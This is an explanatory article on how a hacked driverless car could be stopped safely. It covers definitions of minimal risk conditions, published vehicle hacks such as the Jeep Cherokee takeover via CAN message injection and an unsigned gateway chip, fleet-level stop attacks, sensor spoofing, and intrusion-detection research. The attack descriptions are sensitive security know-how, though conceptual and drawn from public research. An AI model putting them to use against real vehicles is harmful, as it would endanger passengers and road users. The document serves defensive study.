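# Stopping a Hacked Self-Driving Car Safely

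## What a self-driving car is made of and what counts as a safe stop

A self-driving car uses computers to steer, accelerate, brake and watch the road. Like other modern cars, it has radio links to the outside world, and researchers have used such links to reach the steering and brakes of production cars. Unauthorised access of this kind is an intrusion if it lets someone read, change or send data inside the car. The car may have to stop after an intrusion, and this is harder to arrange than a stop after a breakdown.

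An electric car with no steering wheel or pedals is carrying two passengers in the middle lane of a motorway at 110 km/h. An intruder has broken in over the mobile network and can send messages that look like the car's own. Monitoring software raises an alarm because the driving computer sent one command to the brakes and they received two. Stopping seems wise, but the computer that would plan the stop, the cameras that would find the hard shoulder and the brakes that would slow the car all connect to the in-car network that the intruder has reached, and neither passenger can take over.

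### When no human can take over

ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which engineers mostly call SAE J3016, sets out the usual scale of driving automation, from Level 0 to Level 5. At Levels 0 to 2 a person drives, however much the car helps. From Level 3 upwards an automated driving system (the "driving system" from here on) does all the driving within the conditions its makers designed it for, which might be certain roads, weather or hours of the day.

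Levels 3 and 4 differ in the fallback, which is what the driving system does when it cannot continue the trip normally. A Level 3 system hands over to a person in the driver's seat, who must be ready to drive or to get the car off the road. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, said in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) that a Level 3 car may sometimes pull onto a shoulder by itself, but its makers cannot guarantee this, for instance on a bridge with no shoulder. A Level 4 system must perform the fallback without help. Wendling added that a car built only for automated driving is unlikely to have a wheel and pedals.

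The motorway car is a Level 4 car in what ISO/SAE call driverless operation, which means anyone aboard is just a passenger. There may also be a remote operator in an operations centre. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, that operator may ask the car to begin a stop but may not drive it, so the driving system still has to carry out the stop.

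### From the sensors to the wheels

Suppose a lorry ahead brakes hard. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detect the shrinking gap and send their readings to the driving computer. Its software combines the readings into one picture of the road, predicts where the lorry will be over the next few seconds, and picks a path and a speed. The computer then sends a message over an internal network requesting, for example, that the car slow down at 4 metres per second squared.

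The message reaches a gateway, which is one of the car's control units, or ECUs, small computers that each run one vehicle function. The gateway controls which messages may pass between the car's internal networks. Beyond it, the brake control unit calculates the braking force for each wheel and drives the actuators, the pumps, valves or small electric motors that produce that force. At the same time, the inverter, which turns battery current into controlled current for the drive motor, cuts the motor's torque or runs the motor as a generator. Wheel-speed sensors report the effect, and the loop starts again.

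The 2022 EU text put functions such as emergency braking on a scale of milliseconds and choices such as changing lane on a scale of seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 3 centimetres in a millisecond and about 30 metres in a second.

A real car has many more control units than this. *REACT* (Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how vehicles could respond to attacks, describes a typical layout in which designers group the units by function, such as entertainment, driver assistance or powertrain, and connect them by several kinds of network. These include the CAN bus, a shared line for short messages that originally carried no proof of who had sent them. A brake unit on such a line cannot determine from a well-formed message alone whether it came from the driving computer or an intruder. The intruder doesn't have to start near the brakes. *REACT* also describes "stepping-stone"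 attacks, which begin in a weakly protected unit such as the entertainment system and move on to a more important one.

Every link in this chain also needs electricity, and an electric car has two supplies. A high-voltage battery, commonly at around 400 or 800 volts, powers the inverter and the drive motor. A low-voltage supply, most often 12 volts, powers the computers, the sensors, the steering and usually the brakes, and a converter keeps its small battery charged from the large one. If the car loses only the high-voltage supply, it can no longer propel itself, but it can steer and brake for as long as the small battery lasts. Losing the low-voltage supply is much worse. In many ordinary cars a driver could still use the pedal to push fluid to the brakes, but the motorway car has no pedal.

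A stop channel consists of the sensors, computer, wiring, power supply and actuators that together can stop the car. A car may have more than one channel, but a second channel adds less protection the more of these parts it shares with the first.

### What "stopped safely" means

A minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that brings the car to its final stop, and a minimal risk condition is the state it ends in. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the international standard for these manoeuvres, defines the condition as a "stable, stopped" state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The aim is the safest stop the car can achieve, which is seldom the quickest, and the car may break a traffic rule to achieve it. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the driving system cannot return to normal driving by itself, so an intruder can end the trip just by triggering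 the manoeuvre.

The definition of a minimal risk condition did not always require the vehicle to stop. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) quoted the J3016 wording of the time, which described a "condition" that reduces the risk of a crash and did not mention stopping. The British standards body's vocabulary entry, BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), shows the change because it keeps earlier versions. In January 2020 the entry described a state in which "the likelihood of a collision is minimised". By June 2020 it described a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The EU rules of 2022 have much the same wording, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) kept it while rewriting several neighbouring definitions.

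The two tests can give different results. A car crawling along the hard shoulder towards the next exit might pass the January 2020 test but would certainly fail the June one. A car stopped in the middle lane at night could pass the June test if driving on would have been more dangerous, even though hardly anyone would call its risk of a collision minimal. The later wording is easier to apply, because an inspector can check whether a car is standing still more easily than whether its risk is the lowest possible. However, it does not specify where the car must stop.

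The draft UN Regulation No. 185, which the United Nations (2026) put to governments in July 2026, uses the latest name, "mitigated risk condition", which no longer implies that the risk is as low as it could be. The car still ends up stopped. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed guidance describes a car at a full stop with its parking brake on, possibly in its lane, on a shoulder, beyond an exit or in a parking space. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft's reporting rules, points out that the draft does not define an unsafe place to stop and that manufacturers would not have to report a stop made in one.

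Whether a stop in a live lane counts can depend on why the car stopped there. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), proposed splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best state the car can reach now, given everything wrong with it. The *expected* condition is the state a sound driving system would reach in the same vehicle on the same road. If a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic or a blizzard blocks the road, no driving system could reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane meets both descriptions. But if the car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check the way to the shoulder, a stop in the lane is only the attainable condition. The driving system has failed to reach the expected one, which is still a stop on the shoulder.

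Smith's main argument for the split is that the definition of Level 4 is circular without it. If a minimal risk condition is whatever state the driving system manages to reach, every system that can stop reaches one, and Level 3 disappears as a category. He also considers a car with no adequate backup power supply. If the main supply fails, people may still expect as much of the car as before, and the car falls short. Weak security looks like the same kind of case, so a manufacturer whose cameras are easy to blind over the network can't use that weakness to justify a stop in the middle lane.

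Smith admits that the proposal has a drawback, because someone has to decide where the driving system ends and the rest of the car begins, and it is not obvious which side a brake actuator belongs on. Intrusions make this problem worse. If an intruder blinds the cameras, the driving system has failed, as with the deer. But if the intruder disables the steering motor, the vehicle has arguably failed, as with the driveshaft, and stopping in the lane becomes acceptable even though the passengers are in equal danger in both cases.

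The definitions also leave a gap over what should stop a hacked car. A minimal risk manoeuvre is, by definition, performed by the driving system. ISO has a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", for a function of the vehicle itself that brings the car to a controlled stop when a Level 3 user has not responded for a long time, or when a catastrophic event has left the driving system unable to control the car. A driving system under an intruder's control fits neither case, because it may be working perfectly but following the intruder's instructions.

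### Why an intruder is not just another fault

Safety engineering for cars developed around faults. The EU rules define a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions. A companion definition covers fog, missed detections and foreseeable misuse by passengers and other road users. An attack from outside fits neither definition well, and security has its own standard, ISO/SAE 21434. BSI and ISO also give non-malicious examples of reasons for a stop: a breakdown, a failed driving system, a car leaving the conditions it can handle, or a person not taking over.

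The usual protection against faults is a spare, and the arithmetic behind spares shows what an intruder changes. The chance of losing both of two brake controllers is the chance of losing the first, multiplied by the chance of losing the second *given that the first has gone*:

P(both) = P(first) × P(second | first)

Suppose, for illustration, that each controller has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1 in 100 million. But if an intruder breaks into the first controller and the second runs the same software, the same attack will probably work on both. The last term in the formula is then close to 1, and the spare adds almost no protection. Ordinary faults can also have a shared cause, such as water in a connector or the loss of a common power supply. Designers try to find these causes and separate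 the parts, but an intruder searches for the ones they missed.

Unlike a worn valve, an intruder can also choose when to cause a failure, staying quiet for weeks and then acting when the car is at full speed in a tunnel. The intruder can then watch what the car does and respond to it. If the software switches to a backup camera, the intruder can attack the backup next. If the software restarts a control unit, the intruder can try again as the unit comes back up. If the car stops at every sign of an intrusion, the intruder can leave it standing in traffic by faking a sign convincingly.

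Hamad and colleagues sort the results of intrusions into five groups, each of which can interfere with a safe stop differently. False information could make the car treat a shoulder as clear when a van is parked there. False timing delays a command that was correct when it left the computer, and at motorway speed the car travels about 3 metres in a tenth of a second. Disclosure of data does no direct harm, but it can show the intruder how the car reacts. Unavailability means a unit doesn't respond when the car needs it. Altered behaviour is the hardest to plan for, because the unit still responds but does something else. One kind of result can also lead to another, so Hamad and colleagues link the groups in their model. They note that shutting off the affected unit doesn't always solve the problem, because the car may depend on it.

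### The reference car

The calculations in the following sections all use the motorway car: an electric car of 2,000 kg, travelling at 110 km/h (30.6 m/s) on a level road. Its kinetic energy, the energy it has because it is moving, is half its mass times the square of its speed:

E = ½mv² = ½ × 2,000 kg × (30.56 m/s)² ≈ 934,000 J, or about 0.93 MJ

The same car would gain that much energy by falling about 48 metres. To stop, the car has to lose all that energy as heat in the brakes, as charge returned to the battery, through drag from the air and tyres, or in a collision.

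Because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, the early part of a stop removes most of it. At 55 km/h, half its original speed, the car has a quarter of its original kinetic energy, about 0.23 MJ. If the brakes slow the car at 5 metres per second squared for three seconds before the intruder disables them, the car is still travelling at 56 km/h but has lost about 74 per cent of its kinetic energy.

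## How an intruder gets from a radio link to the brakes, steering and motor

The motorway car's mobile radio isn't wired directly to its brakes, so an intruder has to get through three stages to control the car from a distance: entry, movement and command. Entry means running the intruder's own program on a unit that communicates with the outside world, such as the cellular unit or the entertainment system. Movement means getting from that unit, usually through a gateway, to the network that carries driving messages. Command means sending messages that the brake unit, the steering unit or the inverter will act on. An intruder who stops at entry may be able to track the car and listen to its passengers, but can't drive it.

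Researchers demonstrated command first, in 2010, and entry from a distance a year later. In between, critics could argue that the danger was unrealistic.

### From a laptop in the car to a phone call

In 2009, researchers from two American universities, including Karl Koscher, bought two new cars and took them to an abandoned airstrip. They plugged a laptop into a port in the dashboard and sent their own messages over the CAN bus. According to *How to hack a self-driving car* (Ornes, 2020), they falsified the fuel gauge, locked the doors, locked the brakes and killed the engine. They could also release individual brakes, whatever the driver did with the pedal. They could not steer, because hardly any cars at the time let a computer turn the wheels.

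The technique is called message injection. A CAN message has a label for its subject, such as wheel speed, but nothing to prove who sent it. Every unit on the line receives the message, and any unit that needs that label acts on the contents.

Critics of the 2010 results pointed out that someone sitting in the car with a laptop could just as well cut the brake lines. In 2011, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues at the same universities responded with *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*. They broke into a mass-produced saloon by four routes: a music disc, the diagnostic tool that mechanics plug into cars, Bluetooth, and a phone call to the car's cellular unit. Each route gave them the same control as the laptop had.

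The routes differed in how many cars they could reach. Someone had to insert the disc into each car's player. One form of the Bluetooth attack required a transmitter near the car for a quarter of an hour in one trial and for more than twelve hours in two others. The phone call worked from any distance. The mechanic's tool was arguably the most worrying route, because a malicious program on one tool could spread to others in the workshop and infect every car they serviced. The program could then stay inactive in each car until a chosen date.

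The researchers could move easily between networks in this saloon. It had several CAN buses, but a few units were connected to more than one bus and passed messages between them. By taking over one of these units, the researchers could reach everything else, so they could get to the brakes even through the media player. Industry experts told them that designers usually separate the buses because of line capacity and ease of assembly, not for security as the researchers had once assumed.

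### The Jeep

In 2012, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek also took control of the steering, in a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius. By then some cars could park themselves or steer back into their lane, so their steering units had to accept commands from the network. A feature that improves safety or convenience can thus give an intruder control of another actuator. Miller and Valasek had connected to both cars by cable, and Toyota responded that it was concerned with wireless attacks and that its systems were "robust and secure".

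Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, describe how they got through all three stages without touching the car. To choose a car, they compared the designs of many models, looking for one with plenty of outside connections, a simple internal layout and many computer-controlled functions. They chose a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, partly because they could afford it.

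The researchers entered through the unit behind the dashboard screen, which handled both the radio and the car's internet connection. The Jeep only had to be switched on, and the owner did not have to do anything. The unit's main processor could not send CAN messages, but a separate chip could, and it was the gateway to both of the Jeep's CAN buses. The researchers replaced that chip's software with their own, which sent whatever messages they wanted. They could do this because the chip did not verify the code used to reprogram it (Miller, 2019, *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*).

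Their control over the car then depended heavily on its speed. Some of the most powerful commands were diagnostic messages, which mechanics use to test a unit or take it out of service. Most control units ignore diagnostic messages when the car is going faster than about 5 to 10 mph (8 to 16 km/h). Below that speed the researchers could disable the brakes, stop the engine or turn the steering wheel. *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a *Wired* report that steering control was even more limited, because at that point it worked only in reverse.

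A limit of 16 km/h would matter a great deal for the reference car, because at that speed the car has only about 2 per cent of the kinetic energy it has at 110 km/h. But the limit works only if the speed reading is correct, and Valasek and Miller noted that an attacker might be able to forge the reading.

Losing drive at higher speeds was dangerous in itself. *Wired* journalist Andy Greenberg was on a St Louis highway when the Jeep's motor stopped responding and the car slowed to a crawl as a lorry went by.

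The Jeep also had some protection against contradictory messages. When someone injects a false brake command, the genuine unit keeps sending its own messages, so the brake unit receives both. The Toyota's brake unit followed whichever message arrived more often, whereas the Jeep's detected the conflict and switched off automatic collision braking. This prevented the researchers from slamming on the brakes, but it also let false messages disable a safety function. To get around the protection, the researchers had to silence the genuine unit first, which again worked only at low speed.

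The motorway car is in this situation when its brakes receive two commands. If its brake unit followed the Toyota's rule, the intruder could take control of the brakes. The Jeep's rule would be little better if it made the brake unit ignore the driving computer, because the car has no pedal to fall back on.

In 2016 Miller and Valasek overcame the limit that had restricted their 2015 attack to low speeds. They used a laptop wired to the Jeep, since Fiat Chrysler had closed the remote route. They had studied why the car's safety systems rejected their earlier commands, and found false messages that would override the correct ones. They could now turn the wheel sharply at speed on a country road, make the car accelerate, and brake hard. Their results suggest that the low-speed limit would not have stopped attackers for long if they had spent more time on the problem.

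### What the manufacturers fixed

Miller and Valasek first warned Fiat Chrysler in October 2014. They reported the weakness in the gateway chip in March 2015, and in May they reported that the exposed service could be reached over the mobile network. The company released corrected software on 16 July, five days before *Wired* published its story. The new software stopped the car accepting incoming connections.

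The attack depended on Sprint's mobile network, and Sprint also blocked the port it used, according to CISA's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA) Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015), a US government alert. An attacker then had to be close to an unrepaired car, using its Wi-Fi or a small private mobile base station.

Sprint's block protected cars across the country within days of the story, but repairing the cars took much longer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), a filing with the American road-safety regulator, lists 1,416,832 recalled vehicles. By the April 2016 report, about eight months after the first letters to owners, the company had repaired roughly three quarters of them, and by July 2017 98.6 per cent. The recalled cars may not all have been vulnerable to the attack, since Valasek and Miller estimated the number of vulnerable vehicles in the hundreds of thousands.

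Tesla could repair its cars faster than a recall by post would have. In 2015 Marc Rogers and Kevin Mahaffey showed that they could take over functions of a Model S, and Tesla updated the whole fleet over the air before they presented the work. But the update service is itself a valuable target, because every car is designed to install what it sends.

Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, got further into the same model, starting from a wireless connection and reaching the CAN bus. As in the Jeep, a gateway stood between the dashboard unit and the driving network, but the attackers could reprogram it because it did not verify new code. Miller dates this work to 2016, while Ornes dates the remote takeover of a Model S to 2017 and that of a Model X to 2018.

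Tesla responded by adding code signing to the gateway, so that the gateway installs new software only if the software carries a valid cryptographic signature from the manufacturer. Miller doubts that he and Valasek would have continued past the Jeep's dashboard unit if the Jeep's gateway had verified its code. He also complained that outsiders could not tell how many other manufacturers had added code signing, or to which of their control units.

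### Getting into newer cars

By 2019 some in the industry believed they had secured the routes the Jeep attack had exposed. Andre Weimerskirch of the supplier Lear said, "All of these entrance paths are really closed" (Behr, 2019, *The driverless revolution confronts a hacking menace*).

Researchers have kept finding others. A month before that article appeared, Amat Cama and Richard Zhu broke into a Tesla Model 3 through its web browser at the Pwn2Own hacking contest. Tesla soon issued a fix. In July 2025 the security firm PCA Cyber Security disclosed PerfektBlue, a chain of four flaws in Bluetooth software that several manufacturers use. Someone within Bluetooth range could use it to run programs on the entertainment units of Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda cars, and the owner had to approve at most one step. The software's maker, OpenSynergy, had sent fixes to its customers in September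 2024.

Both demonstrations showed a way into a car, but neither showed control of the brakes or steering. Cama and Zhu put their own commands on the car's screen, and PerfektBlue exposed location, cabin sound and stored contacts. Skanda Vivek, a physicist who models attacks on connected cars, told Ornes that access to a vehicle gives "pretty much" access to any part of it. That was true of the 2011 saloon and of the Jeep, though the Jeep took considerable work on the gateway. It does not follow for a car whose gateway verifies its code, unless the intruder finds another flaw in the gateway.

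Manufacturers are replacing many small control units with a few powerful computers, often running widely used operating systems such as Linux and Android, which affects both how an intruder gets into a car and how they move through its systems. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (Simon, Hammi and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of publicly known flaws in several of these operating systems, excluding flaws in software that would be irrelevant in a car. It lists 1,203 in Automotive Grade Linux and 159 in a recent version of Android Automotive, both used mainly for entertainment and communications. It lists 56 in QNX Neutrino and 33 in VxWorks, which manufacturers use for safety functions.

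These totals are a rough guide at best. Simon and colleagues treat each known flaw as a possible way to attack, whether or not it would work in a particular car. The QNX and VxWorks images they examined also sat on top of Ubuntu, a general-purpose Linux system, so the software may differ from what a production car runs. But they found published attack code or reports of attacks for 710 of the flaws in Automotive Grade Linux, so an intruder could sometimes build on existing work.

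Whether a car's systems share a computer may matter more than how many flaws they have. Entertainment and driver assistance used to run on separate hardware with a gateway between them. Now they may run on one computer, with a program called a hypervisor keeping them apart. Sharing saves money and weight, but an intruder who finds a flaw in the hypervisor could cross from the entertainment side to the driving side without passing through a gateway.

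Simon and colleagues also tried cutting a program off from a service it relied on, which worked against Tesla's published entertainment software and a Red Hat-based system but failed against Android Automotive. In two longer attacks, they gained access to the entertainment system, once through a malicious app from the car's app store and once through a known flaw. They argue that an intruder could continue from there to the brakes or steering if the gateway were vulnerable. They ran all these attacks in software containers, which imitate a car's programs but not its hardware, so the tests are good evidence about entry but weak evidence about whether an intruder could reach a real car's brakes.

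### Why a driverless car is a different target

When Greenberg's Jeep lost drive, Miller and Valasek told him over the phone to switch the ignition off and on again. This gave him back control, and he drove to an empty lot. In a later test at low speed, they disabled the brakes. He pumped the pedal without effect, and the Jeep slid into a ditch. The motorway car has no human driver to provide even this imperfect protection.

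The limits that frustrated attackers in 2015 are also harder to keep in a driverless car. An ordinary car's steering unit can reject large steering commands at high speed because no computer in the car has a good reason to send them. In a driverless car, the unit has to accept them because the driving computer may need to swerve around a fallen ladder at 110 km/h. Engineers could still cap how sharply the wheels turn at each speed, but within that cap the steering unit could not tell a false command from a genuine one by the size of the turn.

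The gateway has a similar difficulty. *Charlie Miller* (McLellan, 2019) reports a talk that Miller gave after joining Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving car company. He described a layout in which the self-driving computers used Ethernet, a fast general-purpose network, while the brakes, steering and acceleration remained on CAN, with a bridge between the two. Such a bridge can block messages from the entertainment system, but it must let the driving computer's commands through or the car cannot drive. An intruder who takes over the driving computer has therefore already completed the movement stage. Authenticating messages would not help much either if that computer holds the keys.

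The largest difference is that one company operates many cars. Miller worried most about long-distance attacks that gain physical control, because one attacker could reach a whole fleet at once. He ranked attacks through Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and tyre-pressure radios second, since they work only within about 30 yards and against a handful of cars. He worried least about attacks through the diagnostic port, which require equipment in each car.

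An intruder can control cars through a company's servers without breaking into any of the cars, but can use only the commands those servers are allowed to send. In June 2024 a group led by the researcher Sam Curry found a flaw in a Kia website for dealers that affected models made after 2013. Starting from a licence plate, they could locate a Kia, unlock it, sound its horn or start it. They did not have to defeat a gateway, because Kia's own service passed on the commands and the cars treated them as genuine. They could not control the steering or brakes, because the service had no commands for them.

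An intruder could do more through the servers for a driverless fleet, which may assign destinations, deliver maps and software, and connect remote operators. Under the EU rules described earlier, a remote operator can ask the car to begin a stop but cannot drive it. If the car itself enforces that rule, an intruder who took over the operator's system could stop cars but not steer them. If only the operator's software enforces it, the intruder may be able to remove the restriction. Kay Stepper of the supplier Bosch told Behr that attackers would target the servers behind connected cars, and that this had already happened.

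Stopping cars could itself be an effective attack. Jeffrey Massimilla, then head of vehicle security at General Motors, thought ransomware more plausible than using a car as a weapon. The owner would get in, find a demand on the screen and have to pay before the car would start. In simulations by Vivek's group, which Ornes describes, stopping 10 to 20 per cent of cars at rush hour brought half of Manhattan to a standstill. Later simulations suggested that 5 per cent could gridlock a five-by-five grid of streets within 15 minutes. In these models, ambulances and fire engines could not get past the hacked cars. The same kind of stop that protects a car's passengers can therefore be what an intruder wants to trigger across a fleet, which is a central problem for remote termination.

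Vivek's group suggested putting connected cars on several small networks, so that a break-in at one would not reach them all. Miller described other measures at Cruise, some of which only a company that owns its cars can take. Cruise could track every car, remove the diagnostic port and lock the bonnet. The cars came back to a garage each night, so staff could update their software there instead of over the air. Cruise kept its cryptographic keys in trusted hardware. Its cars would only make outgoing connections, whereas the Jeep had accepted incoming ones.

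If a car only makes outgoing connections, a stranger cannot connect to it and look for a weakness, as Miller and Valasek did with the Jeep. This rule protects less against an intruder in the fleet's own servers, because the car connects to those servers and acts on their replies. Updating cars in the garage removes the radio link, but it also depends on the company's software being sound. Miller's measures therefore make the cars much harder to attack directly, which leaves the company's computers as the more attractive place to start an attack.

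There is much less evidence of real attacks than of attacks by researchers. Miller told his audience in October 2019 that only researchers had ever hacked a car, which was true only in a narrow sense. Six months earlier, according to Ornes, a hacker had reported getting into the GPS tracking accounts of tens of thousands of cars, whose users had never changed the default password "123456", and could have switched the cars off. Thieves have since forced open headlamps to reach the CAN bus behind them and injected messages that imitate the signals that start the car. Neither case involved a driverless fleet, but the first came close to what Miller feared, because one person could have stopped a great many cars from a distance.

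### Deceiving the sensors without breaking in

An attacker can also mislead a driverless car without running a program on it or sending a message on its networks. A transmitter can imitate GPS satellites, and a light source or an altered object can confuse a camera or lidar. The sensor then gives a false reading, and the rest of the car works as designed. Victor Murray of the Southwest Research Institute told Behr that he had read papers describing attacks on every type of sensor he knew.

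In their 2011 study, Checkoway and colleagues did not regard GPS as a practical way to break into a car, because the receivers they knew of processed the signal mostly in custom hardware, with little software for an attacker to exploit. That design would not have prevented anyone from feeding the receiver a false position, which deceives the car without breaking into it.

The effect of a false GPS position depends on what the car uses it for. Miller said that self-driving cars steer by detailed maps because GPS is far too inaccurate, so jamming it should not push them out of their lane. But in an experiment that Ornes reports, an autonomous vehicle stopped because false GPS signals placed it at its destination. A car may use cameras and lidar to find its lane but still rely on GPS to detect that it has arrived.

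Sensor deception has a shorter reach than an attack through a server, because the attacker usually needs to be near the car or its route. It also leaves more of the stop channel intact. If someone dazzles the motorway car's cameras from a bridge, the driving computer still controls the brakes, and the car may be able to stop using radar and lidar. Verifying who sent each message would not prevent this attack, because the false picture comes from the car's own camera.

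The boundary between deceiving a car's sensors and interfering with its computers is not always sharp. Tyre-pressure sensors report by radio, and in an earlier study that Checkoway and colleagues cite, researchers sent false readings that could mislead a driver. Using radio signals alone, they also accidentally disabled the control unit that received the readings. The two kinds of attack can be hard to tell apart from inside the car. If the driving computer receives a picture of an empty hard shoulder where a van is parked, someone may have fooled the camera or changed the picture on its way through the network.

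## How a car detects an intrusion and decides whether to stop

An intrusion detection system is software or hardware that monitors messages, programs or the car's motion for signs of an intrusion. Its evidence is nearly always indirect. For example, if the motorway car's driving computer sends one brake command and the brakes receive two, the extra command may come from an intruder or from a faulty unit that repeats messages. Nobody in the car can investigate, so the car has to estimate which explanation is more likely and then whether stopping is safer than driving on.

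### Watching the messages

Control units send many CAN messages at regular intervals, so the simplest check is to time them. If a brake message is due every 20 milliseconds and two arrive within 10, something else is probably sending them too. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on CAN Intrusion Detection* (2025) notes that timing checks suit CAN because its traffic is predictable. However, they can miss a masquerade attack, in which false messages keep the normal timing and only the contents change. The Jeep researchers sometimes had to stop a genuine unit from transmitting before the car would respond to their messages, and an intruder who can do that may also be able to copy the unit's timing.

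Another check examines the contents of each message. A message reporting that the car has slowed from 110 to 20 km/h in a hundredth of a second must be wrong. Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 papers on CAN security and describe content checks that range from simple limits on each value to comparisons between several sensors. Recognising a false but plausible value often requires a model of the whole car and its surroundings, which they regard as an unsolved problem.

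In *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, Hossain and Moriano (2026) measured how well content checks work. Using recordings from a real car on a rolling test bench, they trained five detectors to label each message as normal or malicious from its contents alone. The test set had 450,554 normal messages and 14,899 malicious ones. Each detector raised between 384 and 966 false alarms and missed between 1,638 and 3,781 malicious messages. The detector with the fewest false alarms, a neural network, also missed the most malicious messages.

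On a bus carrying 1,000 messages a second, a false-alarm rate of 384 in 450,554 would mean a false alarm nearly every second. A usable detector therefore has to wait for several suspicious messages, which takes time, or look for other evidence before it reacts. The test was also fairly easy because Hossain and Moriano divided the messages at random, which put messages from the same recording in both the training and the test data.

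Hossain and Moriano then made small changes to the messages, assuming the attacker knew exactly how the detector worked. Changes to normal messages caused false alarms less than 2 per cent of the time in every test. Changing malicious messages hid many of them from the detector, including up to 99.7 per cent in an attack on the reversing lights. The researchers did not establish whether the altered messages would still have worked as attacks, so the real danger may be smaller.

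A detector can also identify the sender of a command by its electrical fingerprint. Each control unit produces slightly different signals on the wire, so a detector that has recorded these differences may recognise that a brake command came from the entertainment unit. Serag and colleagues found gaps in this method too, and list distorting the fingerprint among the known attacks. A more basic weakness is that if an intruder has taken over the driving computer, its false commands carry the correct fingerprint.

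Some attacks are easy to detect but hard to counter. If an intruder floods a CAN bus with high-priority messages, any timing check would detect it, but the car's own brake commands may not get through. A safe stop needs both trustworthy data and an available network, but Serag and colleagues counted 88 defence papers that mainly address false or altered data and only five that mainly address keeping the network available.

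### Checking the software

A car can also check its programs directly. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. The car stores the hashes of its approved software in a protected place, recomputes them while driving and raises an alarm if one doesn't match.

Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this on a QCar, a small model car with cameras, lidar and an onboard computer. They tampered with the software that recognises objects, for example by changing which label belonged to which object. The hash check detected a malicious update 0.030 seconds after it began, and the system restored the trusted files in another 0.002 seconds. The design also switches to a backup recognition program, which the researchers had verified in advance, so the car doesn't need an emergency stop.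 In one driving test, the attack began at 10 seconds, while the car was moving at about 0.33 metres per second. The car kept driving and stopped correctly at a stop sign at 20 seconds.

In this test, recovery was quicker than any stop could have been. A full-size car would be harder to protect because it may run dozens of programs, and Tsai and colleagues accept that hashing all of them continuously may be impractical. They suggest checking only the safety-critical files, on a staggered schedule. But if the car checked a file every 5 seconds and an intruder altered it just after a check, the reference car would travel up to 153 metres before the alarm.

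A hash check also misses attacks that leave the software files unchanged, such as exploiting a flaw in approved software or dazzling a camera. To detect a dazzled camera, Tsai and colleagues built a separate detector that compared the model car's behaviour with a model of normal driving, and they tested it by shining a laser into the car's depth camera. After they tuned the alarm threshold on one part of the data, the detector caught all 13,902 attack samples in that part but also flagged 155 of the 3,893 normal ones (about 4 per cent). Without that tuning, the best detector missed about a tenth of the attack samples across the full data set.

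### Comparing commands with motion

An intruder may be able to send false messages at the expected times without changing any files. But to steer the car off the road, the intruder has to make it turn, and the car's motion sensors can measure the turn.

Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, built this comparison into a framework called RAIL. It uses three cues: the difference between the planned curve and the curve the car is actually driving, the time left before a collision, and how unusual the lidar readings are. RAIL converts each cue to a risk *r* between 0 and 1, gives it a weight *w*, and combines the three:

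Risk score = 1 − (1 − w₁r₁)(1 − w₂r₂)(1 − w₃r₃)

In the tests, the weights were 0.3 for steering, 0.4 for collision and 0.3 for lidar, and RAIL intervened when the score exceeded 0.3. For example, a steering risk of 0.8, a collision risk of 0.2 and a lidar risk of 0.1 give a score of 1 − (0.76 × 0.92 × 0.97), or about 0.32, which is just enough to trigger an intervention. A steering mismatch alone cannot trigger one, because even at its maximum it gives a score of exactly 0.3.

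When RAIL intervenes, it doesn't simply stop the car. It selects a correction, such as limiting the steering, braking or capping the speed, and mixes it with the driving system's command:

Applied command = (1 − α) × driving system's command + α × correction

The share α rises with the risk. If the driving system commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared and the correction is to brake at 3, an α of 0.25 keeps the speed steady and an α of 0.75 brakes the car at 2 metres per second squared.

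Wasif and colleagues tested RAIL only in simulation. They injected false steering or acceleration commands for 5 seconds in every 30, and counted an attack as successful if the car crashed or left the road. With RAIL, 34 per cent of attacked runs ended that way, compared with 62 to 75 per cent for three other systems. When they made the lidar report an obstacle that wasn't there, the attack succeeded in 11 per cent of runs with RAIL and 20 to 29 per cent with the others.

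This is a large improvement, but a third of the runs with false commands still ended in failure. A person also took over in 37 per cent of those runs, and the motorway car has no one to do that. Speeds were much lower too, averaging about 23 km/h in the ordinary test drives. Most importantly, the false commands entered before RAIL's safety layer, so the layer could correct them. An intruder who had reached the brake network might be able to add commands after that layer.

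### Choosing a response

REACT, a response system by Hamad and colleagues, is meant to make the first decision inside the car once a detector has raised an alarm. Manufacturers generally plan to send details of an attack to a security operations centre, where experts decide what to do. But Hamad and colleagues cite a warning from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, that responding to a serious attack could take days or weeks.

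The detector sends REACT the attack's origin, the part it affected and which of five outcomes it had: false information, false timing, disclosure of data, unavailability or altered behaviour. Because REACT bases its response on the outcome, it can respond to attacks nobody has seen before.

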